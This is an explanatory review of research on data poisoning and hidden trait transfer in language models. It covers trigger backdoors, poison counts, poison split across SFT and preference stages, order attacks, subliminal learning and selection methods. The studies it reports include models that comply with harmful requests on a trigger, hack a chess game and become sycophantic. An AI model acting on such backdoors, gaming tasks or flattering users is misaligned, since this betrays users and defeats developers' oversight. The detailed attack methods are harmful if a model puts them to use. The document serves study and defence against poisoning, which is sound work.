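Bruijns and colleagues suggest that clean early data shape the parts of the network that settle first. First-layer attention weights reached their final values before those of later layers. In the networks that began with clean data, following a rule depended more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule, such as "Alice".

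Recent data can largely determine how a model behaves in familiar situations, while early data affect how well later training carries over to new ones. Earlier documents had a similar lasting effect in the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues.

### Which ordering advice has support?

Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) showed a similar but smaller effect. Its average rate of harmful answers over the six task orders rose from 2.1% to 8.5% without replay and stayed at 2.1% with both methods. For models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best-supported advice is to include safety examples in every later stage and to test safety after the last one. A developer who can't add safety examples could try different task orders, but has to test them because the most damaging task may not be obvious. These experiments trained only small sets of added weights, so full fine-tuning might give different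 results.

Sorting preference pairs from easy to hard takes little extra work, and the results justify trying it on a model that has little safety training. In single runs on Qwen3 models, the benefit of the full staged method grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. But when Kumar and colleagues used the original models with their safety training intact, the largest improvement over standard DPO was 2.9 points, because the models already gave few harmful answers. Most developers start from models like these, where the order of preference pairs has so far made little difference on tests of this kind.

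The pretraining result comes from experiments too unlike real pretraining to justify reordering trillions of tokens. The networks had at most eight layers, the rules were exact, and the training set for the artificial language had only 1,200 sentences, which the networks saw hundreds of times. A developer could test the idea on a mid-sized language model by moving documents about good AI conduct earlier or later while keeping everything else fixed. The developer would have to compare the resulting models after fine-tuning and include direct tests in unfamiliar situations.

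## What can a malicious data supplier do with the same tools?

A malicious data supplier faces the same teaching problem as a developer, but with a different target and a different cost, because an attacker mainly wants nobody to notice. Zhu and colleagues write the attack as

$$\min_{D}\ \|D_0 - D\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Psi(A(D)).$$

Here $D_0$ is the original dataset, $D$ is the altered one, $A$ is the training algorithm, and $\Psi$ is a condition the trained model must meet, such as letting a particular email through a spam filter. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the data that produces such a model.

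### What counts as a small change

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, show that the best attack depends on how the attacker measures the change to the training data. Their example uses the number of days a lake in the American Midwest was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the line flat.

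An attacker who minimizes the sum of the squared changes tilts the whole record, lowering the number of ice days in the early years and raising it in the later ones, by at most 5 days each. An attacker who minimizes the sum of the absolute changes adds about 170 days to the last year and leaves the others alone, because the years at the ends affect the slope most. The changes in the tilted record total about 255 days, but a reviewer looking for odd values would probably miss them and would catch the 170 extra days of ice at once.

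Mei and Zhu also calculated attacks on two classifiers. One attack made alcohol content look like almost the only sign of a good wine, and the other made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". By their measure, these attacks changed the data 28% and 41% less than simpler attacks with the same result. The calculation requires a convex loss and full knowledge of the learning algorithm. Many poisoning problems are NP-hard, but *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) identifies a family for which a greedy method has theoretical guarantees.

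Nobody can calculate the fewest examples needed to attack a large language model. In most of the experiments below, researchers simply wrote or collected examples of the behaviour they wanted, so their counts show how many examples are enough, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

### What different suppliers control

Suppliers differ in which part of the data they can change. The table shows four kinds of control applied to the earlier problem, where only two contrast cases distinguish the four refusal rules.

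| The supplier can | Who might be able to | Effect on the choice of refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write examples | Authors of web pages, contractors who write demonstrations | Can teach any of the four rules, or add a rule nobody considered |
| Label examples | Annotators who mark the better of two responses | Can teach any of the four rules if the data include the contrast cases |
| Select examples | A company that filters or resells data | Can remove the contrast cases, so the learner returns whichever rule it already favours |
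| Order examples | Whoever runs the training software | None on a version-space learner, some on a neural network |

A supplier who can only select from truthful examples can never exclude the correct rule, but can stop the learner from identifying it. False labels are more powerful, but they conflict with any correct labels the developer has for the same cases.

A supplier who writes examples can avoid this conflict by inventing a situation that the developer's data don't cover. This is how a backdoor works. The rule "refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present" is consistent with every clean example, as long as none of them contains the trigger.

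### The number of poisoned examples

Researchers used to describe an attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly assumed 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs of each combination and some extra dataset sizes.

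The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tried.

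A possible explanation is that clean examples without the trigger leave both the normal rule and the backdoored one in the version space, so adding a million more doesn't exclude the backdoor. The attacker only has to teach one exception, and the number of examples this takes need not grow with the rest of the data. A neural network still needs some minimum amount of training on the exception, which fits the attack's failure with 100 documents.

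These backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. A trigger that produces gibberish is also very different from a lasting change in a model's values.

Where the poisoned examples appeared in fine-tuning mattered more than how much clean data there was. Mixing them evenly through the data worked best. When they all came first, later clean training weakened the backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they all came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work, but 20 were not.

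Twenty poisoned examples worked better at the beginning of training than at the end. The clean training that came first seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also had little effect when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, because the last steps barely changed the weights.

### When clean data help the attacker

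In those experiments, clean data neither helped nor hindered the attacker much. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on requests to name a bird. In the poisoned examples, "Michael" made the request and the answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, other people made the request and the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use. After training on both, the model often answered unrelated questions as someone from the nineteenth century would, but only when the prompt mentioned Michael.

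The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poison alone | Poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 obsolete bird names for Michael | 20,000 current bird names for other people | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, with an instruction that invites it | Ordinary answers to similar tasks, with a normal instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
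| 500 handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 digits without that patch, labelled correctly | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The behaviour measured in the second row is general misalignment in conversation, and in the third it is labelling other digits as 7 when they carry the patch. Clarke and colleagues also got the effect with lists of numbers that had no visible sign of the trait.

Clean examples play the same role here as the contrast cases in the refusal example. Every poisoned bird example contains both a task, naming a bird, and a trigger, the name Michael, so the model could connect the old-fashioned style with either bird questions or Michael. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the style. By adding them, the developer completes the attacker's teaching set, because they are evidence against the connection with bird questions but not against the one with Michael.

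Clarke and colleagues turn this into a small model based on ridge regression. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for the learner to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is far more prominent in each example than a name.

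With their illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 when there is no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, 100,000 matching clean ones raise $L$ only to 0.06.

The experiments mostly follow this pattern. General instruction data did not produce the bird effect. In the cheating experiment, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching clean examples, and to 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of other digits had no such effect, so the amount of data can't explain the result.

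The formula doesn't cover every case, since one model learned the number-list backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also tested only two small language models, on poisoned data they had made themselves.

Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly matter, but every dataset in their Llama fine-tuning already contained contrast cases, with as many harmful requests answered by refusals as poisoned requests. The extra clean data were ordinary harmless requests, so their finding need not conflict with this result.

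The cheating experiment also shows a risk of inoculation prompting, the method of adding an instruction to flawed training data. Given a normal instruction, the model behaved about as well as before training. But if only the flawed examples carry the added instruction, that instruction can become a trigger for the flawed behavior. Because the effect depends on the mixture, a developer who tests a supplier's data alone could find almost nothing wrong with it.

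### What can an attacker do with order alone?

Shumailov and colleagues made the strongest claims about data order in 2021. They assumed an attacker inside the training system, for example in the software that reads data from disk, who could choose which examples the model trained on next. Their experiments used image classifiers and a small text classifier.

Feeding whole batches to an image classifier in a harmful order reduced its accuracy from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the images into new batches according to their loss reduced accuracy to 31% or less. The order of whole batches hardly affected a text classifier, but regrouping could reduce its accuracy from 91% to 57%.

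They also planted backdoors without altering any image. At each step, the attacker calculated how training on images with the trigger would move the weights, then looked for ordinary images that would move them in a similar direction. When the attacker had access to the model, the trigger worked 91% of the time on average. Without access, it worked 68% of the time, compared with 99% when the attacker could alter images and labels.

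In these backdoor attacks, the attacker could repeat some images and leave others out as well as reorder them, so the attacks are a form of selection, though they are often described as attacks on order. The results also varied widely. For a different trigger, the best rates were only 34% with access and 18% without.

A recent test of order alone found a much smaller effect. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a digit classifier on 60,000 images and let an attacker with full access choose the first 100. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in ordinary training. Adding 200 artificial images reduced accuracy to between 86% and 88% in most cases, even though the developer shuffled the data. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between the effects of reordering examples and creating new ones is large.

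An outside supplier normally doesn't control the order of training data. Zhang and colleagues state this as an assumption and insert their poisoned documents at random positions. Someone who posts a web page can't decide when a model will be trained on it, and shuffling destroys whatever order a contractor's file had. Attacks on order are mainly a risk from insiders and compromised training systems.

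### Poison in more than one stage

A supplier may still have some influence over timing, because demonstrations go into SFT and comparisons go into the preference training that follows.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied an attacker who can alter both the SFT data and the preference data. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. To do this, the attacker replaced some refusals in the SFT data with harmful answers and swapped which response was marked as better in the preference data.

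Poisoning 2% of the refusals in SFT, or about 90 examples, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean data afterwards reduced this to nearly zero. The table shows the results of poisoning one or both training stages for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
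| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting the poison between stages works better than concentrating it in one. The evidence is modest for DPO. Poisoning only the preference pairs already worked 92.8% of the time, and the last row shows that a larger total can do worse if too little of it is in DPO. The poisoning percentages also refer to two different datasets, so a total of 1.5% doesn't always mean the same number of examples.

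The case is stronger for reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Poisoning the SFT data had almost no effect when the reinforcement learning was clean, and poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect when the SFT data was clean. Poisoning both made the trigger work in the larger models but not in the smallest. A developer who tested either dataset in an otherwise clean training run would have missed the attack.

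In machine teaching terms, the first stage changes the learner that the second stage teaches, as midtraining did in the cheese experiment. After clean preference training, the model no longer shows the backdoor behaviour, but its weights can keep a trace that makes the behaviour easier to teach again.

The combined attack works only if the same trigger appears in both datasets, so the attacker needs access to both. When two attackers used different triggers and both triggers appeared in a prompt, the one from the later stage dominated. When clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and a poisoned reward model, it suppressed the early backdoor so well that the reward model could not reactivate it.

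### What survives later training

An attacker who can poison only pretraining data needs the effect to last through every later training stage. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by pretraining models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design and had no control over the later training.

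Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. Two used a trigger, one to make the model produce gibberish and the other to make it repeat private instructions from its prompt. A third made the model favour one product over another, or accept a false comparison such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth attack, which used a trigger to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack was the easiest to preserve, and lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

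Safety training includes many harmful requests with refusals, so it directly opposes the attack that failed, but it contains little or nothing about which brand of printer is more reliable. Souly and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. When they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor that switched the models to German weakened sharply. About 100 such examples brought its success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in a smaller model.

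Hubinger and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models that reasoned privately before answering. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that backdoors from poisoned web pages would also survive. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments show that a backdoor that seems to be gone can still make a later attack easier.

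Of the four attacks on pretraining, the biased comparisons come closest to changing a model's values. They need no trigger, so they affect every user who asks about the subject, and they can last because later training doesn't specifically target them. A tester could find the bias by asking an ordinary question about the subject, but would have to think to ask it.

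## Can values be steered through data that look harmless?

In most of the attacks described so far, someone reading the poisoned examples could have seen something wrong with them. *Subliminal learning* is harder to catch because the model acquires a trait from data that do not mention or visibly express it.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. They told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.

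Researchers usually call the first copy the teacher, but it only generates data and doesn't choose the target, so *source model* is clearer. The second copy is the *student*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the source model's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the source model had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the source model wrote code instead of numbers. Numbers from a misaligned source model led a student to give harmful answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

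The trait transferred mainly when the source model and the student were the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed any text about counting or spelling. A second copy of Qwen trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on a letter-counting test. But a Nemotron model trained on Qwen's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as before. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

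### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this limit. Suppose the source model and the student start from the same weights. The source model takes one small gradient step on a loss $L$ that measures how poorly it shows the trait, changing its weights by $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$. Its outputs on some unrelated inputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights.

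The student sees only these outputs. As Zhang and Chen (2026) explain in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a gradient step towards matching them moves the student's weights in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$. If the step size is $\alpha$, the effect on the trait loss is about

$$\nabla L\cdot \alpha J^\top J\Delta = -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so for small enough steps the student doesn't get worse at the trait, and it gets better whenever the trait changed the unrelated outputs at all.

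Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is $a$, and its output on number prompts is $a+b$. Training the source model to prefer owls raises $a$ to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student starts from the same weights and is trained to match that output, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. The student ends up with half the source model's preference for owls, although none of its training data was about owls.

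Suppose a different model's number output is $b-a$. Training this student to output 1 moves its weights to $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.5$, so its preference for owls decreases. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a student because its outputs depend on its weights in a different way.

Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem covers only the student's first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a full training run of a small handwritten-digit classifier. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The source network trained on digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the source's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

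At 78% of the steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned the extra outputs just as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes that the digit outputs and extra outputs have separate final layers, so they can affect each other only through the layers they share.

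Shared starting weights don't always lead to transfer. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then taught a copy of each to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that started from the original weights were trained only to match the copy's outputs for digits. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the confusion, wider ones picked up less, and two convolutional networks picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, the weights that changed during the clothing training hardly affected the outputs for digits.

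### Choosing preference pairs for a hidden trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, showed that a teacher can get a similar effect without generating any data. Their method, *logit-linear selection* (LLS), is pool-based teaching with a target described in words. The teacher starts with an ordinary collection of preference pairs and a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait. For a prompt $p$ with a better response $r^+$ and a worse response $r^-$, a language model calculates the score

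$$w = \left[\log P(r^+\mid p,s) - \log P(r^-\mid p,s)\right] - \left[\log P(r^+\mid p) - \log P(r^-\mid p)\right].$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the better response when given the description of the trait, and the second measures this without it. Suppose the model assigns log-probabilities of −40 and −42 to two answers about baking bread, a gap of 2. With "You really love owls" as the system prompt, the log-probabilities become −40.5 and −42.8, a gap of 2.3. The pair's score is the difference between the gaps, 0.3, even though neither answer mentions owls.

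The teacher keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them with DPO, without the system prompt. The teacher writes nothing new and keeps the original labels, although Aden-Ali and colleagues cut the responses to 20 tokens for both selection and training. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the experiments also left out pairs directly related to the trait.

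### Why weak correlations add up

Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible prompt and response. Each entry is the log-probability of that response. If the table has *low rank*, each entry is approximately the product of a vector for the system prompt and a vector for the prompt and response:

$$\log P(r\mid p,s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r).$$

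In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture on the method, Shetty (2026) reports that vectors of about 10,000 numbers capture most of the structure in real models. Untrained models don't have this structure, which develops during pretraining.

Substituting the approximation into the score gives

$$w \approx v\cdot\left(\psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-)\right), \qquad v = \phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),$$

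where $\varnothing$ is an empty system prompt. The vector $v$ is the direction in which the description of the trait moves the model. A high score therefore means that the difference between the two responses points slightly in that direction. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default position, and leaves the vectors for prompts and responses alone. Training on many pairs then pushes the model roughly along the sum of their differences.

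Suppose each pair's difference is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along $v$ is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. The teacher has 200,000 pairs and keeps the 5% with the highest scores, whose average component along $v$ is about 0.02.

| Training pairs | Total push along $v$ | Total push in other directions | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
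| 1 selected | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 selected | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 selected | 206 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 random | about 1 either way | 100 | about 0.01 |

The push along $v$ grows in proportion to the number of selected pairs. In other directions the pairs partly cancel out, so their combined push grows only with the square root of that number. Each selected pair is almost unrelated to the trait, but the combined push of 10,000 pairs is mostly towards it.

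Real pairs share features such as a helpful tone, so their directions aren't random, and the push from these features adds up too. Aden-Ali and colleagues therefore expect the method to work less well on SFT data, where the responses often all point towards some other behaviour. The differences within preference pairs are more varied.

The same explanation applies to number lists. For responses that a model writes under system prompt $s$, the average of $\log P(r\mid p,s)-\log P(r\mid p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So when a system prompt tells a model to love owls, the numbers it writes are, on average, slightly more likely under that prompt than without it.

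### What selection has taught so far

Aden-Ali and colleagues used LLS to teach students to prefer an animal, reply in Spanish and adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The student replied in Spanish even though all the selected pairs were in English. The selected pairs also worked on students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends this to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users. Depending on how they were selected, subsets of a public preference dataset made every student tested more sycophantic or more misaligned than a random subset did.

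The theory predicts transfer between models if they have similar vectors $\psi(p,r)$ for the same text. But transfer through number lists mostly fails, so this similarity can't hold equally well for every kind of data. The theory doesn't predict which kinds will produce transfer.

It does suggest that somebody who controls only the preference labels could plant a signal, because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the sign of its score. If an annotator labelled 10,000 random pairs so that every score was positive, the cosine with $v$ in the illustration would be about 0.62. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the original labels, so this is only a prediction from the simplified picture. Relabelling would also be easier to detect than selection, because about half of the labels would contradict an honest annotator's.

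Selection by description also has legitimate uses. Syla and Li suggest it as a way to find data for a wanted behaviour that takes less computation than LESS, because it doesn't need gradients. The teacher only has to describe the behaviour, which suits developers whose target is a written document. How well the method works depends on how the scoring model responds to that description.

### Ordinary text as a carrier

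Unlike a list of random numbers, an answer to a normal question would not look out of place in most alignment datasets. Draganov and colleagues (2026) gave everyday instructions to a source model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that a strict filter connected with that preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, including students based on other models, an effect called *phantom transfer*.

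In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues compared text with numbers as carriers of a trait. They scored each response by how much more likely the trait's system prompt made it, a simpler version of the LLS score. With numbers, students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring responses acquired stronger animal preferences than students trained on random ones, and the lowest-scoring responses had almost no effect. Students trained on the selected numbers also acquired preferences for elephants and dogs, which earlier attempts had failed to transfer.

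The same selection strengthened transfer through text but not through numbers when the source model had 7 billion parameters and the student was a different model with 3 billion. To look for traces of meaning in the data, Shah and colleagues then calculated a *persona vector* for each animal. This vector is the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses that show a trait and responses that don't. Text responses further along the vector had a stronger effect on students, but the vector did not predict the effect of number responses.

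The text therefore seems to contain faint hints that a careful reader could in principle find, such as a pattern in word choice. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the phantom transfer data. So far, an attacker faces a trade-off, because the signal that is hardest to see is also the hardest to pass to a different model.

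Shah and colleagues also tested training in which the student writes the responses itself and learns from the probabilities that the source model gives to each token. They used a system prompt to instruct the source model to reply in a particular language, but blocked every token in that language during training. After training on the 50 highest-scoring prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still replied in Hindi 83% of the time, compared with 44% after training on 50 random ones. With Chinese and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 25% and 9%. The prompts were ordinary and the student wrote all the responses, so the signal was only in the source model's probabilities.

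### Triggers and actions that never appear in the data

In *indirect poisoning*, the behaviour the attacker wants never appears in the training data. Most backdoors in earlier experiments were direct, since the data showed both the trigger and the response. Dubiński and colleagues trained a source model to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then trained student models only on number lists it generated. In a separate experiment, they steered a source model to cheat at a chess game that a player can win only by hacking it.

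| Behaviour | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| French after a female name | 90,000 number lists with the source model's probabilities | 23.5% | 0% with a male name or no name |
| French after a female name | 4.5 million number lists as plain text | 8.5% at the end, 17.0% at its highest | 0% with a male name or no name |
| Trying to hack the chess game | 100,000 number lists with the source model's probabilities | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

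Students trained on numbers from an ordinary model, or from one steered in a random direction, tried to hack the chess game in at most 7.3% of episodes, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating.

In the first and third rows, the student learned from the probabilities the source model gave to 32 possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the one token it wrote. A company that trains a small model to imitate a large one may well do this, but somebody who posts a web page or sells demonstrations normally supplies only text. The second row is closer to that situation, and the effect was weaker even with 50 times as many lists. An attacker who can include the behaviour itself in the data needs far less of it, as little as 250 documents for a simple backdoor in pretraining.

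### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

Most experiments on open models use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their width is its *rank*. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank of 1 means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

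Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA. In their experiments, transfer rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues found that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving model, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 lists, the trait transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning. So LoRA makes subliminal learning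 easier but isn't necessary for it.

The additional lists helped because they were new. When Feng and colleagues repeated 10,000 lists up to 40 times, models at the higher ranks still acquired less of the trait than they did from two passes over 25,800 different lists. Feng and colleagues also got transfer with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists, but not when they repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps. This corrects the conclusion of Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that transfer needs an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

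### What does the student learn?

Blank and colleagues had a different explanation of what happens inside the models, based on *steering vectors*. These are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The team calculated how the system prompt "You love cats" shifted the source model's activity on average, and found that the activity of students trained on numbers the source model generated shifted in a similar direction.

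Blank and colleagues tested whether the vector causes the transfer by changing the source model. When they kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the model's activity, the numbers it generated hardly transferred the preference to the student. When they removed the system prompt and added the vector, the numbers transferred the preference. In the student, undoing the shift along the learned vector removed more than half of the effect. The vector is therefore a major cause, though they acknowledge that it doesn't explain the whole effect.

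Their account helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the animal's vector to a Qwen model never made the model name that animal, and none of those preferences transferred through numbers. The account also fits the failure of traits to transfer between different models, because a vector's side effects on number lists are specific to one model. Steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly treats the source model as a random network that turns a trait into arbitrary patterns, which only a student with the same network can trace back to the trait.

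Schrodi and colleagues traced the transferred preference to rare positions where source models with different preferences would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these positions out of training eliminates the effect. An older explanation was that certain numbers are linked to certain animals, so making "owl" more likely also makes those numbers more likely. This can't be the whole cause, because Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such links.

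Dubiński and colleagues found a limit to the steering-vector account. They trained a source model to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. A student trained on the source model's word lists and ordinary answers, along with its probabilities, learned part of this task. The student's answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the source model and 27% for a simple linear formula.

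A steering vector trained directly on the task matched the student on whole numbers, with both at 39%. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector fell to 11%, while the student fell only to 29%. One vector added at one layer therefore can't reproduce everything the student learned, although a combination of changes at several layers might.

### Why limiting the change can strengthen it

*Regularisation* is any method that restricts how freely a model can fit its training data, such as the penalty on large weights in ridge regression. Feng and colleagues found that in several settings it helped models pick up hidden traits rather than protecting against them. Low ranks had this effect, and a penalty on the size of the weight changes let high-rank students acquire a preference they would otherwise have missed. In LLS, a larger $\beta$ in DPO, which holds the student closer to its reference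 model, also strengthened transfer.

They suggest that gaining a fondness for cats is a simple change that explains small patterns across all the number lists. A student can also memorise the lists, but this requires a more complicated change as lists are added. Regularisation and a larger number of different lists both favour the simple change. In machine teaching terms, both alter how the learner ranks the rules that fit the data.

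This explanation is plausible but not established. Full fine-tuning on a large dataset transferred the trait even though the resulting change wasn't simple by one measure Feng and colleagues tried. In a digit classifier similar to Kitkana and Arora's, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, so too much restriction may leave the student unable to represent a complicated trait. Feng and colleagues also reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so the effect may usually be smaller than those results suggest.

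Whether a dataset carries a hidden trait depends on the learner, so a developer who trains a test model on a supplier's data and sees no effect may still see one after changing the rank, penalty or amount of data.

### Do these traits count as values?

A value affects what someone does, sometimes leading them to give up other things they want, and it lasts when circumstances change. The transferred preferences for animals fit little of this description. They are more than a habit of repeating a word, since students mention the animal in unrelated stories, and Blank and colleagues note that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. But the preference never has to compete with any other goal the model might have.

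Sycophancy and misaligned answers are closer to values because they concern how a model treats its users. But the tests mostly measured how student models answered selected questions, and a model might act better or worse than its answers suggest.

The chess experiment is the best evidence about actions. The students took many steps in a computer environment where they could win only by cheating, and on average they won 43.2% of their games. However, Dubiński and colleagues had optimised the source model to cheat in this one game, and the base model already cheated sometimes. They don't show that the students became more willing to cheat elsewhere. They were concerned about more complicated forms of misalignment, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, but studied simpler behaviours because they could measure them reliably.

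There is also evidence that the traits can be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on number lists with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, but in 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen. A preference that disappears when the model is given a different name is more like a backdoor than a value. That might be enough for an attacker if the developer's usual system prompt triggers the preference.

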